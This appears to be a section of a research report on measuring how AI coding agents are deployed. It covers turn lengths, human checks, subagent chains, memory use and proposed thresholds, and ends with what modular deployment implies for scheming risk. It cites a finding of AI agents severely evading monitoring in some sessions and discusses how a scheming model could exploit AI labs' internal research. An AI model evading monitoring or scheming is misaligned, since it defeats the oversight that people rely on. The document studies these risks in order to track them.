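Entire.io's tool saves each coding session's transcript alongside the developer's code. Developers choose to install it, and if their project is public, the transcripts are too. Baumann and colleagues find these projects through GitHub's code search, download the transcripts and remove personal information. The records include user messages, tool calls, timings and, where the coding agent supports it, subagent transcripts.

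One study repeated Anthropic's measurement of turn length without Anthropic's data. Among the Claude Code users in its sample, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Anthropic had reported a median of about 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile that peaked at over 45 minutes. The two studies cover different people and different months, so the differences don't establish a trend, but both found that most turns are very short and a few last more than 45 minutes.

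The 55-minute figure is imprecise. The whole collection has about 229,000 user messages, so only around 229 turns lie above the 99.9th percentile, and fewer in Claude Code, which supplies 69% of the sessions. Entire.io's own project accounts for about 16% of all sessions, so if a few of its engineers began leaving agents to run overnight, the 99.9th percentile could rise sharply even if everyone else worked as before.

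The two studies disagree more about how often Claude stops to ask a question. Baumann and colleagues found that it did so in about 3% of turns and were surprised by how far this fell below Anthropic's figures. Part of the gap may arise because Baumann's team seems to count uses of a special tool for asking the user questions, which would miss a question that Claude writes at the end of its reply. Anthropic had Claude read the surrounding session to work out why it had stopped, which should catch both kinds. The *SWE-chat* transcripts are public, so another researcher could test this explanation by counting both.

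The records are especially useful for studying unity, the property that company figures cover worst. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent. A researcher can learn little from this figure alone, because a session counts even if a subagent only ran one quick file search. But with the subagents' transcripts, a researcher could measure the longest chain of dependent work and check whether the lead agent kept the plan.

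Memory is harder to study this way. A transcript can show an agent opening a file of its own notes, but if the software loads the notes automatically at the start of a session, the transcript may not include a tool call for it.

The sample misses private company code, work outside programming, and developers who don't want strangers to read their sessions. The researchers also filtered out data that seemed to come from automated bots, which probably removes some of the agents with the least human contact. The tool also never publishes a transcript if the developer gives up and discards everything the agent wrote. The average session in the collection scores 73.2 out of 100 for success, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero. A failed eight-hour job is the sort of session a developer might discard,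 so the collection could make long unsupervised work look more successful than it is.

The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers could be handing over more work, or different developers could have joined. The number of projects more than tripled between the April and September releases, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Following only the 205 projects from the first release would help to separate the two explanations.

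A second public source goes back further than Entire.io's tool, which launched in February 2026. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, saved with SpecStory, a tool that stores coding-agent chats as timestamped text files. The sessions come from 1,441 public projects, none of which overlapped with the early *SWE-chat* data. If the longest turns grew in both collections, it would be much harder to attribute the growth to one tool's users. *SWE-Together* (2026) also draws on smaller collections donated by developers, including one called DataClaw.

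Public records let researchers ask questions that the collectors didn't have in mind. Baumann and colleagues cite an outside analysis of real work by Transluce, a nonprofit AI research group, that found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of *SWE-chat* sessions. Such evasion is closer to the underlying concern than turn length is, though it isn't the same as scheming.

### Code sites, routers, workplaces and product indexes

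Public code on GitHub is the easiest trace to collect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This share roughly measures how widespread agents are, but not how much they did in each project. GitHub also records reviews of proposed changes, so an outsider could track the share of agent-written changes that developers accept without a visible human review. That would be a decent measure of the final human checkpoint in public projects, but it wouldn't cover what the agent did before proposing the change. Like Amplifying's counts, this measure also misses private code and unlabelled agent work.

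Model routers such as OpenRouter let customers reach many companies' models through one service. OpenRouter publishes token counts by model and by application, so an outsider can follow how many of its tokens go to known coding agents and how many to other software, provided the applications identify themselves. A router could also link the requests that one job sends to several companies' models, which no single model developer can do. But router data excludes subscriptions and purchases made directly from a developer or cloud company, and router customers are probably more interested than most in comparing prices. Token counts by application also don't show how long each job was or who held its goal.

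Workplace telemetry, meaning usage data that software reports automatically, can include the private code that GitHub traces miss. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records from companies that use Jellyfish's engineering management software. It puts the 99.9th percentile of turn length at roughly 90 minutes by late April, well above the figures from Anthropic and *SWE-chat*. Some of the difference comes from waiting. One agent in the sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another only checked something every ten minutes.

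The method of calculation matters as well. Jellyfish defines the length of a turn as

wall minutes = (end time − start time in seconds) ÷ 60 + 1

The shortest possible turn is therefore one minute, which is also the median Jellyfish reports. Because this median can't go any lower, it can't show whether typical turns are getting shorter.

Jellyfish also reports that people had little involvement in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. It defines involvement as the share of the turn's time in which a person is active, so much of this contrast follows from the definition. A person who types for one minute has a 50% share if the agent works for one minute, but a 1% share if it works for 99 minutes, even if the person reads every line as it appears. The telemetry also can't distinguish a person who interrupts the agent from one who gives it more information.

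Outsiders can't repeat the study because the data belong to Jellyfish. But any employer can collect similar telemetry from Claude Code, so a group of employers could pool their figures without asking Anthropic. The pooled figures would still leave out freelancers, hobbyists and firms that don't monitor their engineers.

Public indexes of agent products, such as the academic AI Agent Index, record what developers disclose about their systems. They are best suited to tracking persistence and human checks, because a researcher can look up whether memory is on by default and which actions need approval. An index with dated entries would also show when a default changed. Indexes leave out systems that companies build for their own use, and like Presgraves's scores, they describe what a product can do rather than how people use it.

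### Assessment by invitation

Some outsiders are given access to companies' internal information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR studied internal models and non-public usage information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February to March 2026. METR's next exercise, from August to October 2026, concerned AI research at Anthropic, so the two don't form a series on the same question at the same companies.

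Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the Anthropic assessment lasted 11 weeks and included interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Because the range is so wide, readers would want to examine the other evidence themselves.

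Outsiders mostly can't follow these measures. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These protections are valuable because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

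In November, the chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information because it was commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding the information makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

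OpenAI had a different kind of control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because its communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication. METR (2026) had an informal understanding that the review was only to protect confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

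METR's openness about these terms makes its findings more credible, and nothing suggests that either company changed METR's conclusions. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return next year has a reason to be accommodating, and readers can't measure how much that matters.

Outside access is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company kept the authority to require some redactions, and that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests matter more than access for following deployment, because tracking a trend requires the same figure, with the same definition, several times a year.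 Six people with excellent access can still find things that no published statistic would reveal.

### What companies could publish

A short set of quarterly figures would fill most of the gaps. Companies with their own agent products could calculate many of these figures from records they already keep.

| Figure to publish | Gap it would fill | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent run time in turns of different lengths, with waiting time separate | Whether long turns are a large part of agent work | Little, if the figures are company-wide |
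| Share of all requests in each band of human-time task length | Whether typical jobs are growing | Privacy, because a model must read the requests |
| Actions between human checks, with machine checks counted separately | Whether people or software supervise the agent | Details of automated checks could help attackers |
| Longest chain of dependent work, and who set each subgoal | Whether one agent holds the goal | Trade secrets, for a company's own research |
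| Share of sessions that use an agent's own note about unfinished work | Whether agents carry plans forward | Privacy |
| Tokens and revenue from agents, chat and fixed pipelines | Whether agents are gaining on modular deployment | Trade secrets |

The last figure would need customers' help, because API requests are hard to link. A customer's software could tag each request with a random job number and a label showing whether a person, fixed software or another agent started that step. The AI company could then count steps per job without reading any of the text. Some customers would leave the labels off or get them wrong, so the company should also publish the share of traffic that had them. Anthropic has called for companies to work together on privacy-protecting ways to link requests. A shared job number would also work for jobs that use several companies' models.

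Privacy is a serious objection to publishing transcripts, but a much weaker one to publishing totals. Anthropic and OpenAI have already released company-wide figures based on private sessions. Rare uses are harder to report, because a rule that hides small groups to protect customers may also hide the first few very long-running agents, which a study of unified agents most needs to find. Companies could report how many groups they left out and the combined size of those groups, without describing them.

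The trade-secret argument for withholding data is stronger for some figures than for others. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and the length of customers' turns reveals little about either. A competitor might, however, copy how a laboratory organises agents for its own research. Publishing revenue by product would also help competitors, though a delay of a quarter or two would reduce the harm. OpenAI has already published Codex's share of tokens and the number of agents its own staff run at once, so at least one company has judged that the benefits of releasing such figures outweigh the drawbacks.

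Anthropic also withholds information because some of it could help malicious actors. This concern applies to details of which attacks get past an automated monitor, but less to an overall miss rate, which Anthropic has published for auto mode.

Outside evaluators would be more useful if they had a fixed set of figures to check. A company could agree in advance that it may redact examples and explanations, but not the figures or any change in their definitions. The evaluator would recalculate the figures from the company's records and confirm that they covered the same products as the previous quarter's. For example, when Claude Code's default approval setting changed in August 2026, the company could have calculated that month's figure under both the old and new settings, so that outsiders could link the earlier figures to the later ones.

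## What readings would show that deployment is not moving toward unified long-horizon agents?

The strongest evidence against a shift toward unified agents would be a year in which test horizons kept rising while experienced users' turns, runs of unchecked steps and chains of dependent work stayed about as long as before. Any one of those three measures could stay flat for other reasons. The result would also count only if people had agreed on the readings before the data arrived.

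Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a good example of fixing a reading in advance. She predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The working week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, so readers can tell roughly how much it should surprise her. Thresholds in hours go out of date quickly. Someone who had chosen a 12-hour horizon as a signpost for December would have seen a model reach it in February. Thresholds that measure growth from a baseline should last longer.

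### Proposed thresholds

No source sets thresholds for the measures in the table below, so the thresholds here are proposals. The baseline is the first quarter of 2027, when the effects of Anthropic's recent changes to default approval should have settled. The comparison covers the next four quarters. "Flat" means within 25% of the baseline in all four quarters, and "doubles" means at least twice the baseline by the last one. "Experienced users" are a fixed group of people who had completed at least 750 sessions with the product before the baseline.

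| Measure | Signpost | Counter-signpost | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length in tests: the best public model's 80% horizon | At least triples, though this is weak evidence alone | Flat | A jump when the set of tasks changes |
| Run time: share of experienced users' agent time in turns with over an hour of active work | Doubles | Flat | A change in the median turn, or in totals that include waiting |
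| Task length in real use: share of experienced users' requests worth over eight human hours | Doubles | Flat | The share of users with at least one such request |
| Steps between human checks: experienced users' median, on jobs worth over one human hour | Doubles | Flat or lower | A jump when a default setting changes |
| Unity: longest chain of dependent work under one agent's goal, in human hours, at the 90th percentile of experienced users' jobs | Doubles | Flat | The number of subagents |
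| Persistent memory: share of experienced users' sessions that use an agent's own note about unfinished work | Doubles, to at least 20% | Below 5% throughout, with memory on by default | The number of accounts with memory on |
| Agents' share of business tokens or revenue, with pipelines in the total | Up 10 percentage points while the average job gets longer | Down 10 points while total AI use grows | A rise with no data on job length |

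The 750-session cut-off comes from Anthropic's February study, in which people used full auto-approval more and more often up to about that point. People with that much practice have probably done most of their learning, so if their habits don't change, inexperience is unlikely to be the reason. Outsiders would need a lower cut-off because the public *SWE-chat* collection averages about 26 sessions per project, and very few of its developers could qualify.

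A threefold rise in the test horizon is a modest requirement. Even the original pace of one doubling every seven months would multiply the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and the pace reported in November would multiply it by ten. Getting a reliable reading may be more difficult. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. If METR could no longer tell whether the horizon had tripled, success rates on real tasks of a fixed length would be the best substitute.

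The other thresholds are judgement calls. Nobody has published a baseline for memory use or for chains of dependent work, so the first quarter's data might show that some thresholds are badly placed. Any changes should be made then, before anyone knows the trend.

Subagent counts are uninformative partly because they depend so much on the product. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compares Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on long coding tasks. Codex starts subagents early and often, but in many of its runs no two work at the same time. Claude Code starts them later, and in its median run several work at once for more than half of the time. If programmers switched from Codex to Claude Code, the number of subagents working at once would probably rise even if the jobs and the lead agent's share of the plan stayed the same.

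A rise in the average score on a general measure of autonomy could also come entirely from modular deployment. Anthropic had Claude rate tool calls from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Routine checks of a computer system's health averaged 8.0 and sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, though both are the kind of small, bounded job that Drexler had in mind.

### Why the measures have to move together

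Separate averages put only loose limits on how many systems combine all the properties of a unified agent. Suppose that 30% of jobs are long, 30% run without human checks and 30% have one agent holding the goal. The share of jobs with all three properties could be anywhere from zero to 30%. In general, if the three shares are a, b and c, the smallest possible overlap is

minimum overlap = a + b + c − 2, or zero if that is negative

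Even if the jobs that pass any one of the three thresholds account for 80% of agent work, the jobs that pass all three could account for as little as 40%. Companies could avoid this problem by reporting the share of agent work in jobs that pass all three. Until they do, the best available evidence is the pattern across measures.

| Test horizons | Run time, steps between checks and unity, among experienced users | Likely explanation |
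|---|---|---|
| Rise | All flat | People prefer modular deployment, or adoption is slow |
| Rise | All rise, in the same jobs | Deployment is shifting toward unified agents |
| Rise | Run time and steps rise, unity flat | Pipelines are getting longer or losing their human checks |
| Flat | All flat | Models can't do longer jobs, so people's preferences remain unknown |

The top row is the strongest counter-signpost because it leaves the fewest other explanations. Rising test horizons make it less likely that jobs are short because agents can't do longer ones. Following experienced users makes lack of practice a less likely reason, and four quarters is long enough to outlast a holiday lull or the effects of one model release. The pattern has to include unity because a faster agent could do a bigger job in the same run time.

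In the bottom row, deployment isn't shifting either. But a better model could reverse that result as soon as it arrived, so it would be much less durable evidence against a shift.

### Do agents work on Sundays?

One reading from outside the AI companies is how businesses' AI use is spread over the week. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, measures this with data from Ramp, a corporate card company. Kharazian reasons that if agents working around the clock made up a growing share of use, AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity, and the weekend share would be rising. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working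 hours.

A simple model gives a sense of what these numbers imply. Let a fraction a of tokens come from systems that run evenly all week, and let the rest follow the same pattern as card transactions. Then

Sunday share = a × 14.3% + (1 − a) × 6.5%

where 14.3% is one-seventh. The latest figure implies that a is about zero. But the figure for late 2025 implies that a was 42%, which is hard to believe. More likely, many of the early users were enthusiasts who worked at weekends, and ordinary office staff have since joined them. The fall is therefore weak evidence that round-the-clock agents have become less common, although the current low level is decent evidence that they account for few of these businesses' tokens.

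The Sunday share can also miss long jobs. A 14-hour job started at six on Friday evening finishes on Saturday morning, and an agent that does a full day's work on a Tuesday lowers Sunday's share. Modular deployment could raise the share, since a pipeline such as a retailer's customer support runs all weekend. Kharazian's result counts against the spread of agents that work unattended for days, but it hardly counts against the spread of agents that do day-long jobs while their users are in the office.

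### A lasting preference or a delay?

Flat readings might only mean that firms are slow to reorganise. Johnston and colleagues recall the economist Paul David's account of how factories adopted electricity. Many first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old layout. The large gains came decades later, after firms redesigned their buildings around many small motors. A company that adds AI components to its existing claims process may be at a similar early stage.

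Johnston and colleagues think AI could spread faster than electrification did because trying a new workflow costs much less than rebuilding a factory. Their data suggest a lag of roughly six to twelve months, since OpenAI's staff used Codex in the second half of 2025 much as outside organisations did in mid-2026. If the lag stayed that short, outside organisations should look very different by early 2028, when the proposed comparison ends. Flat readings until then would make a short delay unlikely, but a delay as long as electrification's would remain plausible.

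The reasons firms give for keeping agents on short jobs would help separate the two explanations. Pan and colleagues found three recurring reliability problems in their interviews: teams lacked good tests for their own tasks, agents made more errors as tasks got more complex, and old computer systems limited what agents could do. One team kept older models running because new ones broke its existing agents. Time and money could remove all of these obstacles. Hong reports that no model in Epoch AI's trial met the standard for an employee, so a manager who checks every step may likewise just be responding to unreliable work.

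Firms with a lasting preference for short jobs would keep them short even where agents had become reliable, perhaps because a named person must answer for each decision or because mistakes take months to appear. The best test is therefore to look only at kinds of work where agents succeed at least 95% of the time without help. If experienced teams still divide that work and check each part, unreliability can't be the main reason.

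Firms that have tried both forms of deployment are especially informative. A bank that has never let an agent run overnight might do so next year, but one that used overnight agents for six months and then returned to a pipeline probably had a lasting reason. A few dozen such reversals would be better evidence of a preference for pipelines than thousands of firms that had never tried overnight agents. New companies are also useful because they have no old process to preserve. If start-ups choose unified agents while established firms keep their pipelines, the flat average probably reflects a delay in adoption. If start-ups build pipelines too, a preference for pipelines becomes more likely.

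### False counter-signposts

Run time can fall even as jobs get larger if models also get faster. Suppose experienced users start handing over jobs twice as large, and a new model works 2.5 times as fast. A turn that used to take 60 minutes now takes 48 (60 × 2 ÷ 2.5), so run time falls by 20% while the work per turn doubles. The number of steps can fall too, since a model that writes a file correctly in one go needs fewer steps than one that edits it five times. Measuring work by the time a human would need to do it, either per turn or between checks, would capture the growth.

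New users can also hide growth among experienced ones. In the earlier example of dilution, experienced users' share of turns fell from half to a quarter, while the proportion of their turns lasting more than 45 minutes stayed at two in a thousand. If that proportion had instead risen by 50%, to three in a thousand, the overall rate would still have fallen by 25%, from 1 to 0.75 per thousand (0.25 × 3).

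Dilution may partly explain why Claude Code's longest turns got shorter in early 2026. But dilution would not normally reverse as quickly as the rebound Latent Space describes, so the release of Opus 4.6 probably caused some of the recovery.

Following a fixed group of people solves this problem, but that isn't possible with most published samples. Anthropic's June study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. Such a sample can describe typical sessions in a given month but not how one person's habits change. Anthropic could calculate the fixed-group figure from its own records.

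### False signposts

Relabeling products can raise agents' share of use even if users' work stays the same. Suppose a company's chat app produces 80 billion tokens a month and its agent produces 20 billion, so agents have a 20% share. If the company moves chat features that account for 30 billion tokens into the agent product, the agent share rises to 50%. This could easily happen as Anthropic merges Cowork with its chat app. Publishing the share under both the old and new definitions for one quarter would show how much of the increase came from relabeling.

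Total run time can grow even if every job is short. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) times a night in which Claude Code built 11 features for an iPhone app. A manager session started a new agent for each feature, approved the agent's plan, and merged the result after two AI reviewers had checked it. The agents worked one after another for a total of 14.6 hours, or about 80 minutes per feature.

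The model was working for 26% of that time, or 3.8 hours, about 21 minutes per feature. (An AI agent sorted the timings and estimated that it had put about 10% of the total time in the wrong category.) A log of clock time would show a system running for most of a day, even though the typical job contained less than half an hour of model work. If Blahunka had run all 11 jobs at once on 11 simulators, the night's work might have finished in under two hours, but the summed run time would still have been about 14.6 hours. Ten users doing the same would add 146 hours to the total without making any job longer.

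Blahunka's system counts as unified if the manager had a plan for the whole app and changed later features in light of earlier ones, because it was then doing one long job with helpers. If the 11 features were unrelated, they count as 11 tasks under METR's rule about batches of independent problems. An analyst would have to read the manager's transcript to tell which happened.

A change in default settings can increase the number of steps between human checks and falsely suggest a shift toward unified long-horizon agents, as Claude Code's auto mode probably did in August 2026. Anthropic made auto mode the default on team plans first and left it optional for Enterprise customers, so comparing the two groups can partly correct for this effect. If the number of steps rose by 80% on team plans and by 20% on Enterprise plans over the same few weeks (invented figures), the new default would account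 for roughly 60 percentage points of the rise on team plans. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

That assumption needs checking, because users were already removing approval prompts. By June, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. An analyst should therefore also compare both groups' trends before August.

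### How much should several readings change an estimate?

Suppose an observer thinks deployment is equally likely to be staying modular or shifting toward unified agents. The observer puts the chance of flat run times at 60% if deployment is staying modular and 20% if it is shifting. Flat run times would then favour the modular hypothesis by three to one. Flat steps between checks and flat unity would favour it by the same amount.

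If the three readings are independent under each hypothesis, the observer multiplies the ratios:

odds = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1

probability = 27 ÷ 28 ≈ 96%

But a single change in the data may have produced all three readings. If so, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are only three to one, or 75%. Most real cases fall in between. If each later reading still favours the modular hypothesis by 1.5 to one given the first, the odds are 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 to one, or about 87%.

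The difference is larger for someone who starts out sceptical of the modular hypothesis. An observer who gives it a 20% chance should raise that to 87% after three independent readings, but only to 43% if all three come from the same source.

Sources collected by different researchers may still overlap a great deal. Anthropic's run times, the workplace data from Jellyfish Research and most of the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from Claude Code, so all three could change together if Anthropic made the model faster or changed when it stops to ask questions. A better set of sources would combine public sessions from several companies' agents with Ramp's business data and a repeat of the survey by Pan and colleagues, which covered many kinds of work besides programming.

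Figures that one company controls can also share a bias. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. If a company applies the same commercial test to every figure it releases, three figures that agree are weaker evidence than three from companies with different interests. It can be unclear, too, whether a company stopped publishing a figure because the number became embarrassing or because nobody had time to update it.

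### What a counter-signpost would mean for scheming

Even convincing evidence that deployment was staying modular would lower the probability of scheming only to the extent that deployment shapes models' goals or their opportunities to act on them. The model that sorts a retailer's email may also do week-long programming jobs for another customer, and its developer may have trained it on long tasks regardless of how most customers use it.

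The effect on goals could be very small. Carlsmith's gut estimate of about 25% applies to models trained on long-horizon tasks. He gives no figure for models trained only on short tasks, so suppose it is 10%. Suppose also that evidence of modular deployment raises the chance that developers will train a future model only on short tasks from 10% to 20%. Then

before: 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 10% = 23.5%

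after: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 10% = 22%

Even doubling the chance of short-task training lowers the probability of scheming by only 1.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks developers follow demand closely would use a larger shift and get a larger effect.

The strongest sign that deployment is modular requires test horizons to keep rising, and developers probably achieve that partly by training models on longer tasks. The same sign would therefore be some evidence that models are getting the kind of training Carlsmith worries about.

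The form of deployment still matters. Carlsmith expects strong demand for AI that pursues long-term goals. If customers with capable models kept choosing short jobs, that premise would look weaker and Drexler's view of incentives would look stronger. Developers would then have less commercial reason to train models for very long tasks.

Modular deployment also limits what a scheming model could do. A component that receives one customer's message and returns a category has few tools, no record of earlier attempts and little chance to coordinate a plan. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed to be irreversible. A system built from narrow components could confine such actions to a few places and check them carefully.

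The main objection is that a scheming model would need only a few favourable deployments if they gave it access to something important, most obviously AI companies' own research. Agents there work on the systems that train and monitor later models, and their users are among the least cautious about giving them long jobs. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Modular systems in the rest of the economy would offer little protection if a handful of laboratories ran unified agents, so the thresholds for unity and human checks should apply separately to AI developers.

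Modular deployment might also be temporary. A company can turn on memory or remove an approval step with a software update, and the model would keep whatever goals training had already produced. Evidence of modular deployment is therefore more reassuring about what a scheming model could do now than about whether models will scheme later.

Better evidence about goals would have to come from training. Carlsmith suggests that developers state the episode length for every training process, because otherwise nobody can say which goals extend beyond the episode. He also proposes training models on episodes of different lengths, before they understand their own situation, to see how far ahead their goals extend. A shift toward unified agents would be less worrying if goals stayed within the episode even when episodes were long. But if goals regularly extended past the episode even when episodes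 were short, modular deployment would give little reassurance about them.
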